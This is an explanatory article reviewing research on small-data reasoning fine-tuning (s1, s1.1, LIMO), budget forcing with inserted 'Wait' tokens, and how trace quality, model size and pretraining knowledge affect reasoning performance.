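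*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a lower AIME 2024 score for the starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct: 16.7%, or five problems solved rather than the eight in the s1 evaluation. That three-problem gap is nearly as large as the difference between s1K and the random 1,000. The evidence for the overall effect of training on s1K is much stronger, since the trained model also solved 43 more of the 500 MATH problems.

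### Why wrong traces still work

Claude 3.7 graded the final s1K set and judged only 53.6% of the answers correct. The difficulty filter probably explains part of this, since questions that two Qwen models got wrong are likely to be hard for Gemini as well. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong answers because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning more than the solutions. Fine-tuning treats every token of a trace alike, and a 4,700-token trace that ends in the wrong answer can still contain thousands of tokens of sensible work, such as restating the problem, trying a method and checking the result.

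Li and colleagues tested this idea by damaging traces on purpose. They used the same starting model as s1 and 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. To damage the content, they swapped the traces for an equal number that had reached wrong answers, replaced digits with random ones, or deleted sentences with words like "wait". To damage the structure but keep the content of each step, they had another language model split each trace into steps, then shuffled the steps, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other problems. They trained a new model on each version of the dataset and averaged its scores on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and two other sets of competition problems.

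| Training traces | AIME 2024 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.7% | 54.2% |
| Correct and undamaged | 40.0% | 66.3% |
| All with wrong final answers | 30.0% | 63.1% |
| All "wait"-type sentences deleted | 33.3% | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits random | 30.0% | 62.0% |
| 100% of digits random | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 26.7% | 57.2% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 26.7% | 53.5% |
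| 67% of steps from other problems | 20.0% | 52.0% |
| 100% of steps from other problems | 10.0% | 44.5% |

(Li and colleagues print 56.7% as the starting model's average, but its four scores average 54.2%, which is also the figure they use elsewhere.)

Training on traces with wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 3 points, which may be mostly noise. Deleting 20% of the "wait"-type sentences gave a lower average (62.3%) than deleting 50% of them (65.9%), with no obvious explanation other than chance. Damaging the structure of the traces lowered accuracy far more, and enough damage made the model worse than it was without fine-tuning. Li and colleagues conclude that the content of individual steps in a long trace hardly matters compared with its structure.

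That conclusion is a bit too strong. With only a third of the steps shuffled, deleted or replaced, the averages were between 62.3% and 63.7%, about the same as with wrong answers. Content also mattered a great deal once every digit was random. Randomizing 70% of the digits may have done so little harm because the correct digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus a tenth of the other 70% by chance), while each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A model that imitates such traces would still give the correct digit the highest probability, and would mostly write it. When all the digits are random, the correct one is no more common than any other. So the 70% result may show that enough correct content remained, rather than that the model didn't need it.

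The experiment makes it unlikely that the student learns its mathematics from the traces. The wrong-answer result is the clearest evidence, and it makes it much less puzzling that s1K worked with only 53.6% of its traces correct.

### Activation or imitation

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining on trillions of tokens had already exposed the model to large amounts of reasoning, and that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples "just activates it". They compare this to LIMA, a 2023 project that used 1,000 examples to make a pretrained model follow users' preferences. Zitong Yang, who shared first authorship of the s1 paper, goes further in his doctoral dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026). He argues that if 1,000 examples are enough, the ability must already be in the pretrained weights, and fine-tuning only teaches the model to express it as an explicit chain of thought.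 The dissertation reports the same s1K experiments, so it is not an independent replication.

Li and colleagues have some evidence for this view. They drew up to 128 answers per problem from several models before fine-tuning, and picked the best using a checker that had the correct answers. On a set of olympiad problems, a model fine-tuned on 17,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces did about as well as the best of 2 to 16 answers from the same model before fine-tuning. Models that gained little from extra attempts also gained little from fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, and fine-tuning barely helped it. These results are what one would expect if fine-tuning mostly makes a model's occasional successes more frequent.

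I would be more cautious about crediting pretraining, though, because s1 started from an instruction-tuned model.

The experiment doesn't show whether the ability came from pretraining or from Alibaba's later training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on the 17,000 traces, including two base models, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Seven of the eight improved noticeably, but their dataset was much larger than s1K.

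The other reading is that distillation teaches the student the teacher's habits. On this view, the student may already know the mathematics, but it learns from the traces when to check a step, abandon an approach or stop. The results with damaged traces fit this reading well. After training on shuffled steps, the model began more than 92% of its answers with a phrase like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. If the traces only switched on an existing ability, shuffled ones with the same reflective phrases might have worked nearly as well as intact ones, but the student copied their disorder.

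The model imitated short solutions as readily as long ones. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on ordinary worked solutions from NuminaMATH, its answers got shorter and its MATH-500 score fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. When they used the long traces, its answers to AIME problems grew from an average of 825 tokens to about 15,900.

If habits come from the teacher, a better teacher should produce a better student even when the questions stay the same. Muennighoff and colleagues ran something close to this test a week after releasing s1. They regenerated the traces for the same 1,000 questions with DeepSeek-R1 and repeated the training, which gave them a model called s1.1:

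| Model | Teacher | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Gemini Flash Thinking | 50.0% | 26.7% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7% | 50.0% | 94.4% | 60.6% |

The new traces added only two correct answers on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 they raised the model's score from eight correct answers to fifteen. That gain is as large as the one from the original fine-tuning on AIME 2024, and it came entirely from changing the traces. It is hard to explain if any reasonable set of long traces activates the same fixed ability.

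The new traces were also more accurate, with 63.0% judged correct, but the wrong-answer experiment suggests that this accounts for little of the improvement. R1's traces might be better at bringing out what the student can already do, so the result doesn't rule out activation. It does show that the choice of teacher matters. A newer teacher wasn't always better, since the student did worse when Muennighoff and colleagues used traces from Claude 3.7 instead of R1's.

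## Budget forcing and control over reasoning length

Fine-tuning on 1,000 traces made s1-32B reason at length, but gave no control over that length. OpenAI had reported that o1 became more accurate with more computation per answer, which researchers call test-time scaling, but had not published its method. Muennighoff and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect with budget forcing, which edits a reasoning trace as the model writes it and needs no further training.

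### Shortening and lengthening a trace

In s1's training examples, a marker separates the reasoning from the answer, so the model writes this marker when it has finished reasoning. To shorten a trace, the software running the model inserts the marker at a chosen token limit, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model gives its best answer so far. To lengthen a trace, the software replaces the marker with "Wait" when the model is about to write it, and the model continues reasoning. The software can do this more than once.

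Muennighoff and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many times the letter r appears in "raspberry". s1-32B goes through the word letter by letter. It finds an r in seventh place, bringing its count to 2, but then lists "y" as the eighth letter, merging the double r. It concludes that the answer is 2 and is about to stop. The software then inserts "Wait", which doesn't indicate that there was a mistake or where it was. The model goes back to the question, spells the word out again with all nine letters, and changes its answer to 3.

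### Control, scaling and performance

To compare budget forcing with other ways of controlling length, Muennighoff and colleagues ran each method at several settings on AIME 2024. Let $A$ be the set of runs for one method, $a$ the average number of reasoning tokens in a run, and $f(a)$ the accuracy of that run. They defined three measures:

$$\text{Control} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{I}(a_{\min} \le a \le a_{\max})$$

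$$\text{Scaling} = \frac{1}{\binom{|A|}{2}}\sum_{\substack{a,b \in A \\ b > a}} \frac{f(b)-f(a)}{b-a}$$

$$\text{Performance} = \max_{a \in A} f(a)$$

Control is the share of runs that stayed within the length limits, since $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Scaling is the average slope over all pairs of runs, so it is positive when longer reasoning is associated with higher accuracy. Performance is the accuracy of the best run.

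| Method | Control | Scaling | Performance | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 15 | 56.7% | 5 |
| Token instructions | 40% | −24 | 40.0% | 5 |
| Token instructions with budget forcing | 100% | 13 | 40.0% | 5 |
| Step instructions | 60% | 3 | 36.7% | 5 |
| Step instructions with budget forcing | 100% | 6 | 36.7% | 5 |
| Class instructions | 50% | 25 | 36.7% | 2 |
| Rejection sampling | 100% | −35 | 40.0% | 5 |

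For token instructions, a version of the model was trained on questions that ended with a phrase such as "Think for up to 2048 tokens". The stated limit had little effect on how much the model wrote. It used 7,939 tokens on average with a limit of 1,024, and 7,500 with a limit of 16,384. For step instructions, the traces were divided into steps and the model counted down the steps it had left. With a limit of 16 steps it wrote 123, and the countdown sometimes went below zero. When the software enforced the limit, the model wrote longer steps if it was allowed fewer of them, averaging 96 tokens per step with a limit of 16 steps and 56 with a limit of 256.

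Class instructions ask a model to think briefly or for a long time. Both lowered s1-32B's accuracy, from 50.0% with neither instruction to 30.0% with the instruction to think briefly and 36.7% with the instruction to think for a long time. Even the instruction to think briefly lengthened its reasoning, from 6,109 tokens to 8,033.

Budget forcing gets a perfect control score by construction, because the software enforces the limit. The scaling scores, which average the slopes between pairs of runs, are fragile. In the token-instruction runs, one run averaged 7,108 tokens and scored 33.3%, and another averaged 7,158 tokens and scored 30.0%. The scores differ by one problem, but dividing that difference by only 50 tokens gives a negative slope steep enough to make the overall average negative, although the average of the other nine pairs is positive. The performance measure also favours methods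 with more runs, since it uses only the best run.

### Why rejection sampling gets worse with length

Rejection sampling controls length without altering the reasoning trace. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1 until one fell below a limit, which they varied from 3,500 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. The 3,500-token limit took an average of 655 attempts per problem. Accuracy fell as the limit rose, the opposite of the trend with budget forcing.

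The paper examines a geometry problem that the model solved under a limit of 4,000 tokens but not under one of 8,000. The model went directly to the right approach in the shorter trace and backtracked a lot in the longer one. The paper suggests that short traces are often those in which the model was on the right track from the start, while long ones are often those in which it made mistakes and then questioned them. On this account, the length of a sampled trace partly reflects how well the attempt was going. Choosing short traces therefore selects good attempts, but does not show whether continuing a given trace would help or hurt it. Budget forcing comes closer to testing that, since it intervenes to change the length of a trace.

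The same problem affects one of the best-known results against long reasoning. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (Zeng, Cheng et al., 2025) sampled five answers per question from several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, its distilled versions and QwQ, and ranked each set by length. The longest answers were about twice as long as the shortest but no more accurate, and on the harder benchmarks they were sometimes less accurate. When a model got a question right on some attempts and wrong on others, the correct answers were shorter on average. The selection account predicts this pattern, so on its own it isn't evidence that shorter reasoning would make a model more accurate.

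### How large the gain is

The headline result is that budget forcing raised s1-32B from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, or from 15 problems to 17 out of 30. The full results by number of forced extensions, including those for s1.1, the version that learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, are less impressive:

| Model | Forced "Wait"s | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0 | 50.0% | 26.7% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
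| s1 | 1 | 53.3% | 30.0% | 92.8% | 59.6% |
| s1 | 2 | 53.3% | 33.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| s1 | 4 | 56.7% | 36.7% | 92.2% | 58.6% |
| s1.1 | 0 | 56.7% | 50.0% | 94.4% | 60.6% |
| s1.1 | 1 | 56.7% | 50.0% | 95.4% | 62.6% |
| s1.1 | 2 | 56.7% | 50.0% | 95.4% | 63.6% |

Muennighoff and colleagues report in their main table that s1-32B scores 56.7% on AIME 2024, 93.0% on MATH-500 and 59.6% on GPQA. No single setting in the table above produces all three scores. The AIME score matches the result with four extensions, and the MATH-500 and GPQA scores match the results with two.

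A gain of two problems is also well within the range of chance. Even if the extra reasoning fixed two answers and spoiled none, that would happen a quarter of the time if each change were equally likely to help or hurt. AIME 2025 adds some support for a real gain, since s1 went from 8 correct answers to 11. But s1.1 gained no problems on either exam. Its only clear change was on GPQA, where two extensions added six correct answers out of 198.

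The choice of inserted word seems to matter very little on AIME. With two forced extensions, s1-32B stayed at 50.0% with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no inserted word, and reached 53.3% with "Wait", solving one more problem. On MATH-500, blocking the end-of-thinking marker without inserting a word lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 90.2%, so a word helps keep the continuation useful.

Further extensions help less, and accuracy on AIME 2024 flattened out by the sixth. Blocking the marker too often can also send the model into repetitive loops. The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, sets a hard limit on reasoning length. In a separate test with step instructions, Muennighoff and colleagues allowed a model up to 512 steps. It ran past the window on 12 of the 30 AIME problems, which caused a large drop in accuracy.

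### Most of the curve comes from cutting

s1-32B's accuracy rises steeply with reasoning length, in a plot that resembles OpenAI's for o1. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that the resemblance is superficial because most of the rise comes from points where the software cut the reasoning short.

Wu compared s1 on AIME 2024 with four other models, including two ordinary instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 32B and 72B. He left DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model out of the shortening test because he could not make it stop reasoning early. Accuracy rose with the token limit in the same way for the remaining four models, even though the two instruction-tuned models had no reasoning training. This is almost inevitable, because each problem needs a certain amount of working, and a lower limit cuts the model off before it has finished on more problems.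 The instruction-tuned models began to get fewer answers right when the limit fell about 100 tokens below what they needed. s1 still answered some problems correctly with two thirds of its output removed, presumably because it often reaches the answer early and spends the rest of the trace checking it.

To test lengthening, Wu added "Wait" after each answer and let the models continue. He sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged over three runs, or two for DeepSeek-V3, after discarding a run of nonsense:

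| Model | Accuracy at first | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen2.5-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

The largest gain was three more correct answers in 90 attempts, for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. The models often opened with a phrase such as "Let's re-check this" and then repeated their solution. After the second "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 reproduced its previous response word for word 86.7% of the time. Raising the temperature to about 2 reduced the copying but made the Qwen models almost useless.

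When answers did change, they did not reliably improve. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, a model went from the wrong answer to the right one after one "Wait" and back to the wrong one after the next. Wu found something similar in the published s1 outputs. s1's answers to two AIME problems kept changing. It solved only the first problem after one "Wait" and only the second after two, so its score was 53.3% both times. Without a way to know when an answer is right, nobody can tell when to stop adding "Wait".

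### Forcing much longer reasoning

Zeng and colleagues extended the same intervention by removing the final answer from each solution to 90 AIME problems and making the models continue 40 times, each time with whichever of "Wait" and "Alternatively" the model assigned the higher probability. QwQ and the smallest distilled R1 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, became steadily less accurate. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter distilled models improved at first and then fluctuated, as did LIMO, a model fine-tuned on 817 examples. Every model changed a wrong answer to a right one less than 10% of the time, and for the models that improved, the benefit levelled off after about ten continuations. When the 32-billion-parameter model started with a wrong answer, it kept that answer 72% of the time. Unlike the comparison of long and short samples, this experiment tests the effect of extra reasoning,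 which was small or negative.

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy rose and then fell as reasoning got longer. They tested three distilled R1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, blocking the end-of-thinking marker and adding "Wait" repeatedly. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. GSM8K has more than 1,300 test questions, so changes of this size are much more reliable than a difference of two problems on AIME.

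Their explanation is that extra reasoning makes the model's answers more varied. They measured this with entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and grows as its answers spread out. On GSM8K, the small model's entropy increased from 0.23 to 2.79 as its traces grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. To show why more variety might first help and then hurt, they use a toy model in which an answer is a point on a line. The model's guesses follow a bell curve, and so does the reward. Let $d$ be the distance between the centres of the two curves and $v$ the sum of their variances, which grows as the guesses spread out. The expected reward is then

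$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}\,e^{-d^2/(2v)}$$

If the guesses centre on the wrong place, spreading them out makes some of them land near the reward, but spreading them too far makes most of them land nowhere useful. The best spread is $v = d^2$, so a model that is further off benefits from more variety.

Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains are largely an illusion, which seems too strong. When the correct answer to a math problem is 64, an answer of 63 is as wrong as 12, so random variation around a wrong answer would rarely produce the right one. If accuracy rises by 5 points, the extra reasoning must be making correct answers in particular more likely. The measurements do support their practical advice to use the same token budget for several independent traces and take a majority vote. With about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K question, voting raised the small model's accuracy by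 about 10 points over a single normal trace, whereas one long trace lowered it by about 12.

Muennighoff and colleagues argued that extending one trace works better than running many in parallel. Their evidence was that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model s1-32B was fine-tuned from, could not match s1-32B even with a vote over 64 answers. That comparison mixes the effects of budget forcing and fine-tuning, because only s1-32B was trained on the reasoning traces. When they added parallel methods to a fine-tuned model, a tree search guided by a separate scoring model did better than lengthening a single trace.

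### Where extra reasoning pays

*Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest gains from budget forcing. The study tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024, translated into 55 languages. Raising the budget from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens added about 20 points in English, but an average of only 1.94 points in the other languages. Since 2,048 tokens is very short for a reasoning model on AIME, much of the English gain probably came from letting the model finish, as in Wu's experiment. At equal computation, budget forcing did about as well as sampling several answers from a similar model and picking one with a reward model.

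The best reasoning length also depends on problem difficulty. *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on 1,300 problems, each with a shorter, a medium and a longer solution. The low-effort setting was consistently best on GSM8K, while medium and high effort helped more on harder questions. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) cites earlier evidence that accuracy rises and then falls as the chain of thought gets longer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that wastes tokens after the model has found the answer from reasoning that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Cutting traces short saves tokens in the first case but improves accuracy only in the second.

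Standard benchmarks may miss cases where longer reasoning lowers accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that models stay accurate on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks when they reason for longer. It therefore introduces five tasks designed to find conditions under which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, and adds 15 safety-related tasks. Because the tasks were designed to expose failures, the results show that such conditions exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

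Differences between test set-ups make these results hard to combine. Hariri and colleagues classify budget forcing as "single-trajectory" scaling because all the extra computation goes into one trace, and they distinguish it from methods that compare finished answers or search over partial ones. Within a single trace, a model can recover from an early mistake only by revising its reasoning, which Wu and Zeng and colleagues found models do poorly. Hariri and colleagues also distinguish between replaying an experiment exactly and reproducing its distribution of results. Since s1's scores vary between reruns, a fair test of the two-problem gain would need many runs with and without "Wait". Hariri and colleagues released 1,403,520 sampled attempts from open models to support this kind of study.

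### Reasoning budgets that developers build in

Budget forcing controls length from outside the model, while other methods train the model to respond to a requested length or effort. Ghosal and colleagues cite L1, a 2025 method by Aggarwal and Welleck that uses reinforcement learning to control trace length precisely. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a thinking mode and a reasoning budget. OpenAI's API offers low, medium and high reasoning effort, but OpenAI does not promise a particular length for each setting.

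These settings can make a much bigger difference than "Wait". Muennighoff and colleagues list scores for OpenAI's o3-mini that rise from 56.3% at low effort to 83.8% at high effort on AIME 2024, from 42.1% to 80.9% on AIME 2025, and from 70.6% to 79.7% on GPQA. OpenAI has not published how the settings work, so they may differ in more than reasoning length. Even so, the gains of 27 and 39 points on AIME are hard to explain if extra reasoning only adds randomness. Wu's explanation is that reinforcement learning teaches a model to use more computation productively, whereas budget forcing cuts off or extends reasoning regardless of the state of the solution.

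The benefit is much weaker on questions that depend on knowing facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) covers 14 models. At higher effort, OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy, and a larger thinking budget improved Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 by less than 2%. Google's Gemini 2.5 models, however, gained more than 6% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. This was mainly because they often couldn't finish reasoning within the smaller budget. Longer reasoning did not reduce the rate of made-up answers for most models, and it raised the rate for GPT-5 mini.

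### What this says about base models

None of these budget-forcing experiments used a true base model. A base model has no end-of-thinking marker for the software to insert or block. Wu's instruction-tuned Qwen models are the nearest case, and he had to adapt the procedure for them. He shortened their reasoning by changing the system prompt to require an immediate answer, and extended it by sending the whole conversation back with "Wait" at the end.

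After the second "Wait", the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model repeated its previous response exactly only 1.1% of the time, but the new text seldom led to a correct answer. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model had already reasoned at length before its first answer, so another "Wait" changed almost nothing. Forced extensions helped s1-32B, but less than fine-tuning on reasoning traces did. On AIME 2024, fine-tuning added seven correct answers, and four forced extensions added two more.

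Budget forcing is weak evidence that a model without reasoning training has a hidden ability to correct itself, because it gives the model a chance to check its work when it was about to stop, whether or not the solution contains a mistake. Researchers have also tried fixed rules for inserting "Wait" earlier in a base model's reasoning, which tests whether the word's timing matters.

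## LIMO and the knowledge a base model must already have

The s1 experiment used only one starting model, so it left open which other models would respond similarly to 1,000 reasoning traces. Ye, Huang and colleagues proposed an answer in *LIMO* ("Less Is More for Reasoning", February 2025). They fine-tuned the same instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 817 mathematics problems with long solutions, and reported 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH-500.

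Under the LIMO hypothesis, a few hundred fine-tuning examples are enough, even for difficult tasks, if two conditions hold. The model must have absorbed the relevant knowledge thoroughly during pretraining, and the examples must show in detail how to work through a hard problem, at enough length for the model to use that knowledge. A model that lacks the knowledge should gain little from the same examples.

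### Choosing the examples

In July 2025 the group released a second dataset of 800 problems, a new model and a revised paper, according to the project's code page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025). The new model scored 63.3% on AIME 2024 and 95.6% on MATH-500. According to the same page, the first model scored 44.6% on AIME 2025, which took place after the model was trained. That was lower than its score on the 2024 exam but well above the original s1 model's 26.7% on the 2025 exam.

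According to the revised paper, Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems from competition collections and Chinese school and university exams. They removed every problem that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, solved within four attempts. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen2.5-32B then made 32 attempts at each remaining problem, and the researchers kept the 2,125 problems it solved only one to three times.

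LIMO sampled several solutions to each problem from DeepSeek-R1, a model distilled from it, and QwQ-32B, and scored them with a formula that did not measure whether each step was correct. Length counted for 30% of the score, words such as "check" and "verify" for 20%, tentative words such as "perhaps" for 25%, and connectives such as "therefore" for 25%, with the word counts adjusted for length. LIMO kept the best-scoring solution to each problem, then took the 800 best problem-solution pairs.

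To test whether the score matters, Ye and colleagues sorted correct solutions to the same 500 problems into five quality levels and trained a model on each. Models trained on higher levels were more accurate, but the solutions also differed in length across levels. In the first version of the experiment, models trained on the two lowest levels wrote an average of 230 and 445 tokens per answer, while models trained on the other three wrote about 5,000. Much of the effect may therefore come from the difference between short and long traces.

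The difficulty of the problems also mattered. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions for every problem set. Training on 500 past AIME problems raised the starting model's score on AIME 2024 from 16.5% to 51.5%. Ye and colleagues report a 16-point gain from choosing harder problems. If they measured it against their easiest set, training on 500 easy problems alone raised the score to about 35%.

The table shows how different training sets affected Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The last column averages ten benchmarks, seven of which Ye and colleagues count as outside the training domain.

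| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 79.4% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| 100,000 NuminaMath solutions | 6.5% | 59.2% | 25.8% | 32.3% |
| 114,000 mostly long traces (OpenThoughts) | 50.2% | 80.6% | 42.9% | 58.3% |
| 800 LIMO examples | 63.3% | 95.6% | 70.7% | 78.1% |

The 45.8-point improvement reported in the abstract is LIMO's gain over the NuminaMath model, which did worse than the starting model. LIMO's average gain over the starting model was 28.2 points. The comparison with the OpenThoughts model is more interesting because DeepSeek-R1 wrote those solutions too, but that model's MATH-500 score is suspiciously low. DeepSeek's own distillation of Qwen2.5-32B on 800,000 samples reached 94.3%, so a large dataset does not have to produce such a weak model. The training settings or the evaluation may explain part of the gap.

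The experiment with dataset size is cleaner. Ye and colleagues trained on the best 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 or 2,000 examples from their pool. The score on AIME 2024 was 57.5% with 400 examples, 63.3% with 800 and 69.6% with 2,000. The first 400 examples added 41 points and the next 1,600 added only 12, though that is still a lot on AIME. On MATH-500, the score was already 94.8% with 400 examples and barely changed with more.

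### An older and a newer Qwen

The most direct test of the hypothesis keeps the examples fixed and changes the model. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same data. The two models have the same architecture and number of parameters, but Ye and colleagues say that Alibaba improved the pretraining data for Qwen2.5, particularly the mathematics and code.

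| Starting model | AIME 2024 after fine-tuning | MATH-500 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | 9.2% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.3% | 95.6% |

The newer model scored 16.5% and 79.4% before fine-tuning, and the older model scored lower than that even after fine-tuning. The 800 examples did not make up for whatever Qwen1.5 lacked, and a shortage of parameters can't be the reason because the two models are the same size.

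The test does not isolate the effect of pretraining knowledge. Alibaba may have changed several things between the two releases, including the amount and quality of pretraining text and the instruction tuning that followed. Hariri and colleagues warn that this problem can affect any comparison of released models. The scores after fine-tuning also reflect both the older model's weaker starting point and its response to the examples. A fair measure of elicitation would compare each model's gain over its own starting score, ideally using the two base models, before any instruction tuning.

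The dataset also suits Qwen2.5 better than Qwen1.5. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B judged the difficulty of the problems and wrote some of the candidate solutions. The selection kept problems that this model solved in 3% to 9% of attempts. These were just within reach of a close relative of the Qwen2.5 student, but they may have been far out of reach for Qwen1.5. A dataset selected in the same way around Qwen1.5 would contain easier problems and might have elicited more from that model.

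### What size adds

Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned the 3-, 7-, 14-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on the 800 examples. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 2.5% for the smallest model to 68.3% for the largest, while accuracy on MATH-500 levelled off, at 95.6% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 94.8% for the 72-billion-parameter one.

This comparison varies knowledge along with scale, because a larger model trained on similar text usually remembers more of it. A 3-billion-parameter model could fail because it never learned the methods, or because it learned them but can't keep its reasoning coherent over thousands of tokens, and both explanations predict the same curve.

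In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned models on solutions to problems from the 7,500-problem MATH training set, using either long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview or short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They kept only problems that both teachers had solved, and averaged the scores over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Difference |
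|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2% | 54.3% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | +13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% | 19.5% | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5% | 33.1% | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2% | 31.5% | +3.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2% | 54.3% | +3.8 |

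In both families, long traces beat short ones only above 3 billion parameters. Small models still picked up the style of long traces. When Li, Yue and colleagues compared the 3-billion-parameter Qwen before and after fine-tuning, words like "wait" and "But" had changed most in ranking. After training on long traces, it tended to repeat its thoughts and fail to stop, and its answers averaged 3,385 tokens, against 576 after training on short traces. A mixture of one long trace for every four short ones worked better than either kind alone, averaging 45.9% on the five benchmarks.

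Model size alone does not explain the results in the table, however. Qwen2.5-32B gained 13.7 points from long traces, while Llama-3.3-70B, more than twice as large, gained 3.8 and finished 15 points behind. The teachers could explain part of the difference, since both were Qwen models and may have written in a way that suits Qwen students.

Li, Yue and colleagues came closer to separating knowledge from scale by comparing two 1.5-billion-parameter models, the general Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. Long traces disadvantaged the specialised model much less, and it gained more from a large teacher. The researchers conjecture that small models struggle mainly because they know too little about the domain. The comparison supports the LIMO hypothesis better than the curve across sizes does, but the researchers did not study how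 the composition of the pretraining data affects the result, and the specialised model may also have had more practice in writing out solutions.

They also found that long traces disadvantaged small base models more than instruction-tuned ones. This counts against any claim that pretraining alone prepares a model for elicitation with little or no further training, since at these sizes instruction tuning seems to provide some of that preparation.

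Later results on small student models are mostly consistent with this. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) summarizes findings that these models learn better from short solutions, lose accuracy sharply when trained on even a few long solutions, and do not always benefit from the strongest teacher.

*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* also points out that these studies change what the student learns from but don't determine what its weights retain, so they can't show whether training activated an existing ability or added a new one.

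### The threshold moves with the task

*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that versions of s1.1 with 3 billion parameters or more gained consistently from a higher limit on reasoning tokens. Li, Yue and colleagues' results, by contrast, might suggest that elicitation needs more than 3 billion parameters. The s1.1 study tested models with 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the 1,000 English traces from DeepSeek-R1, on 250 GSM8K problems that people had translated into ten languages. Raising the limit from 500 to 8,000 tokens added 9.4 points for the 14-billion model, the largest gain, and at most 1.8 for the 1.5-billion model.

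This result is compatible with LIMO's 2.5% on AIME for a 3-billion-parameter model, because grade-school problems need much less knowledge than AIME problems. The study also compared long and short reasoning limits, whereas Li, Yue and colleagues compared long and short traces. There is probably no single model size at which prompts, steering or minimal fine-tuning start to work.

The translated problems also allow a comparison that holds the model, its size and the training examples fixed. Only the language changes, and with it the amount of relevant pretraining text. These are the 14-billion-parameter model's scores, with "Wait" added once for s1.1:

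| Language | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | s1.1, 14B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 82.0% | 92.4% |
| French | 67.6% | 83.2% |
| Thai | 78.8% | 84.8% |
| Telugu | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Swahili | 40.4% | 57.2% |

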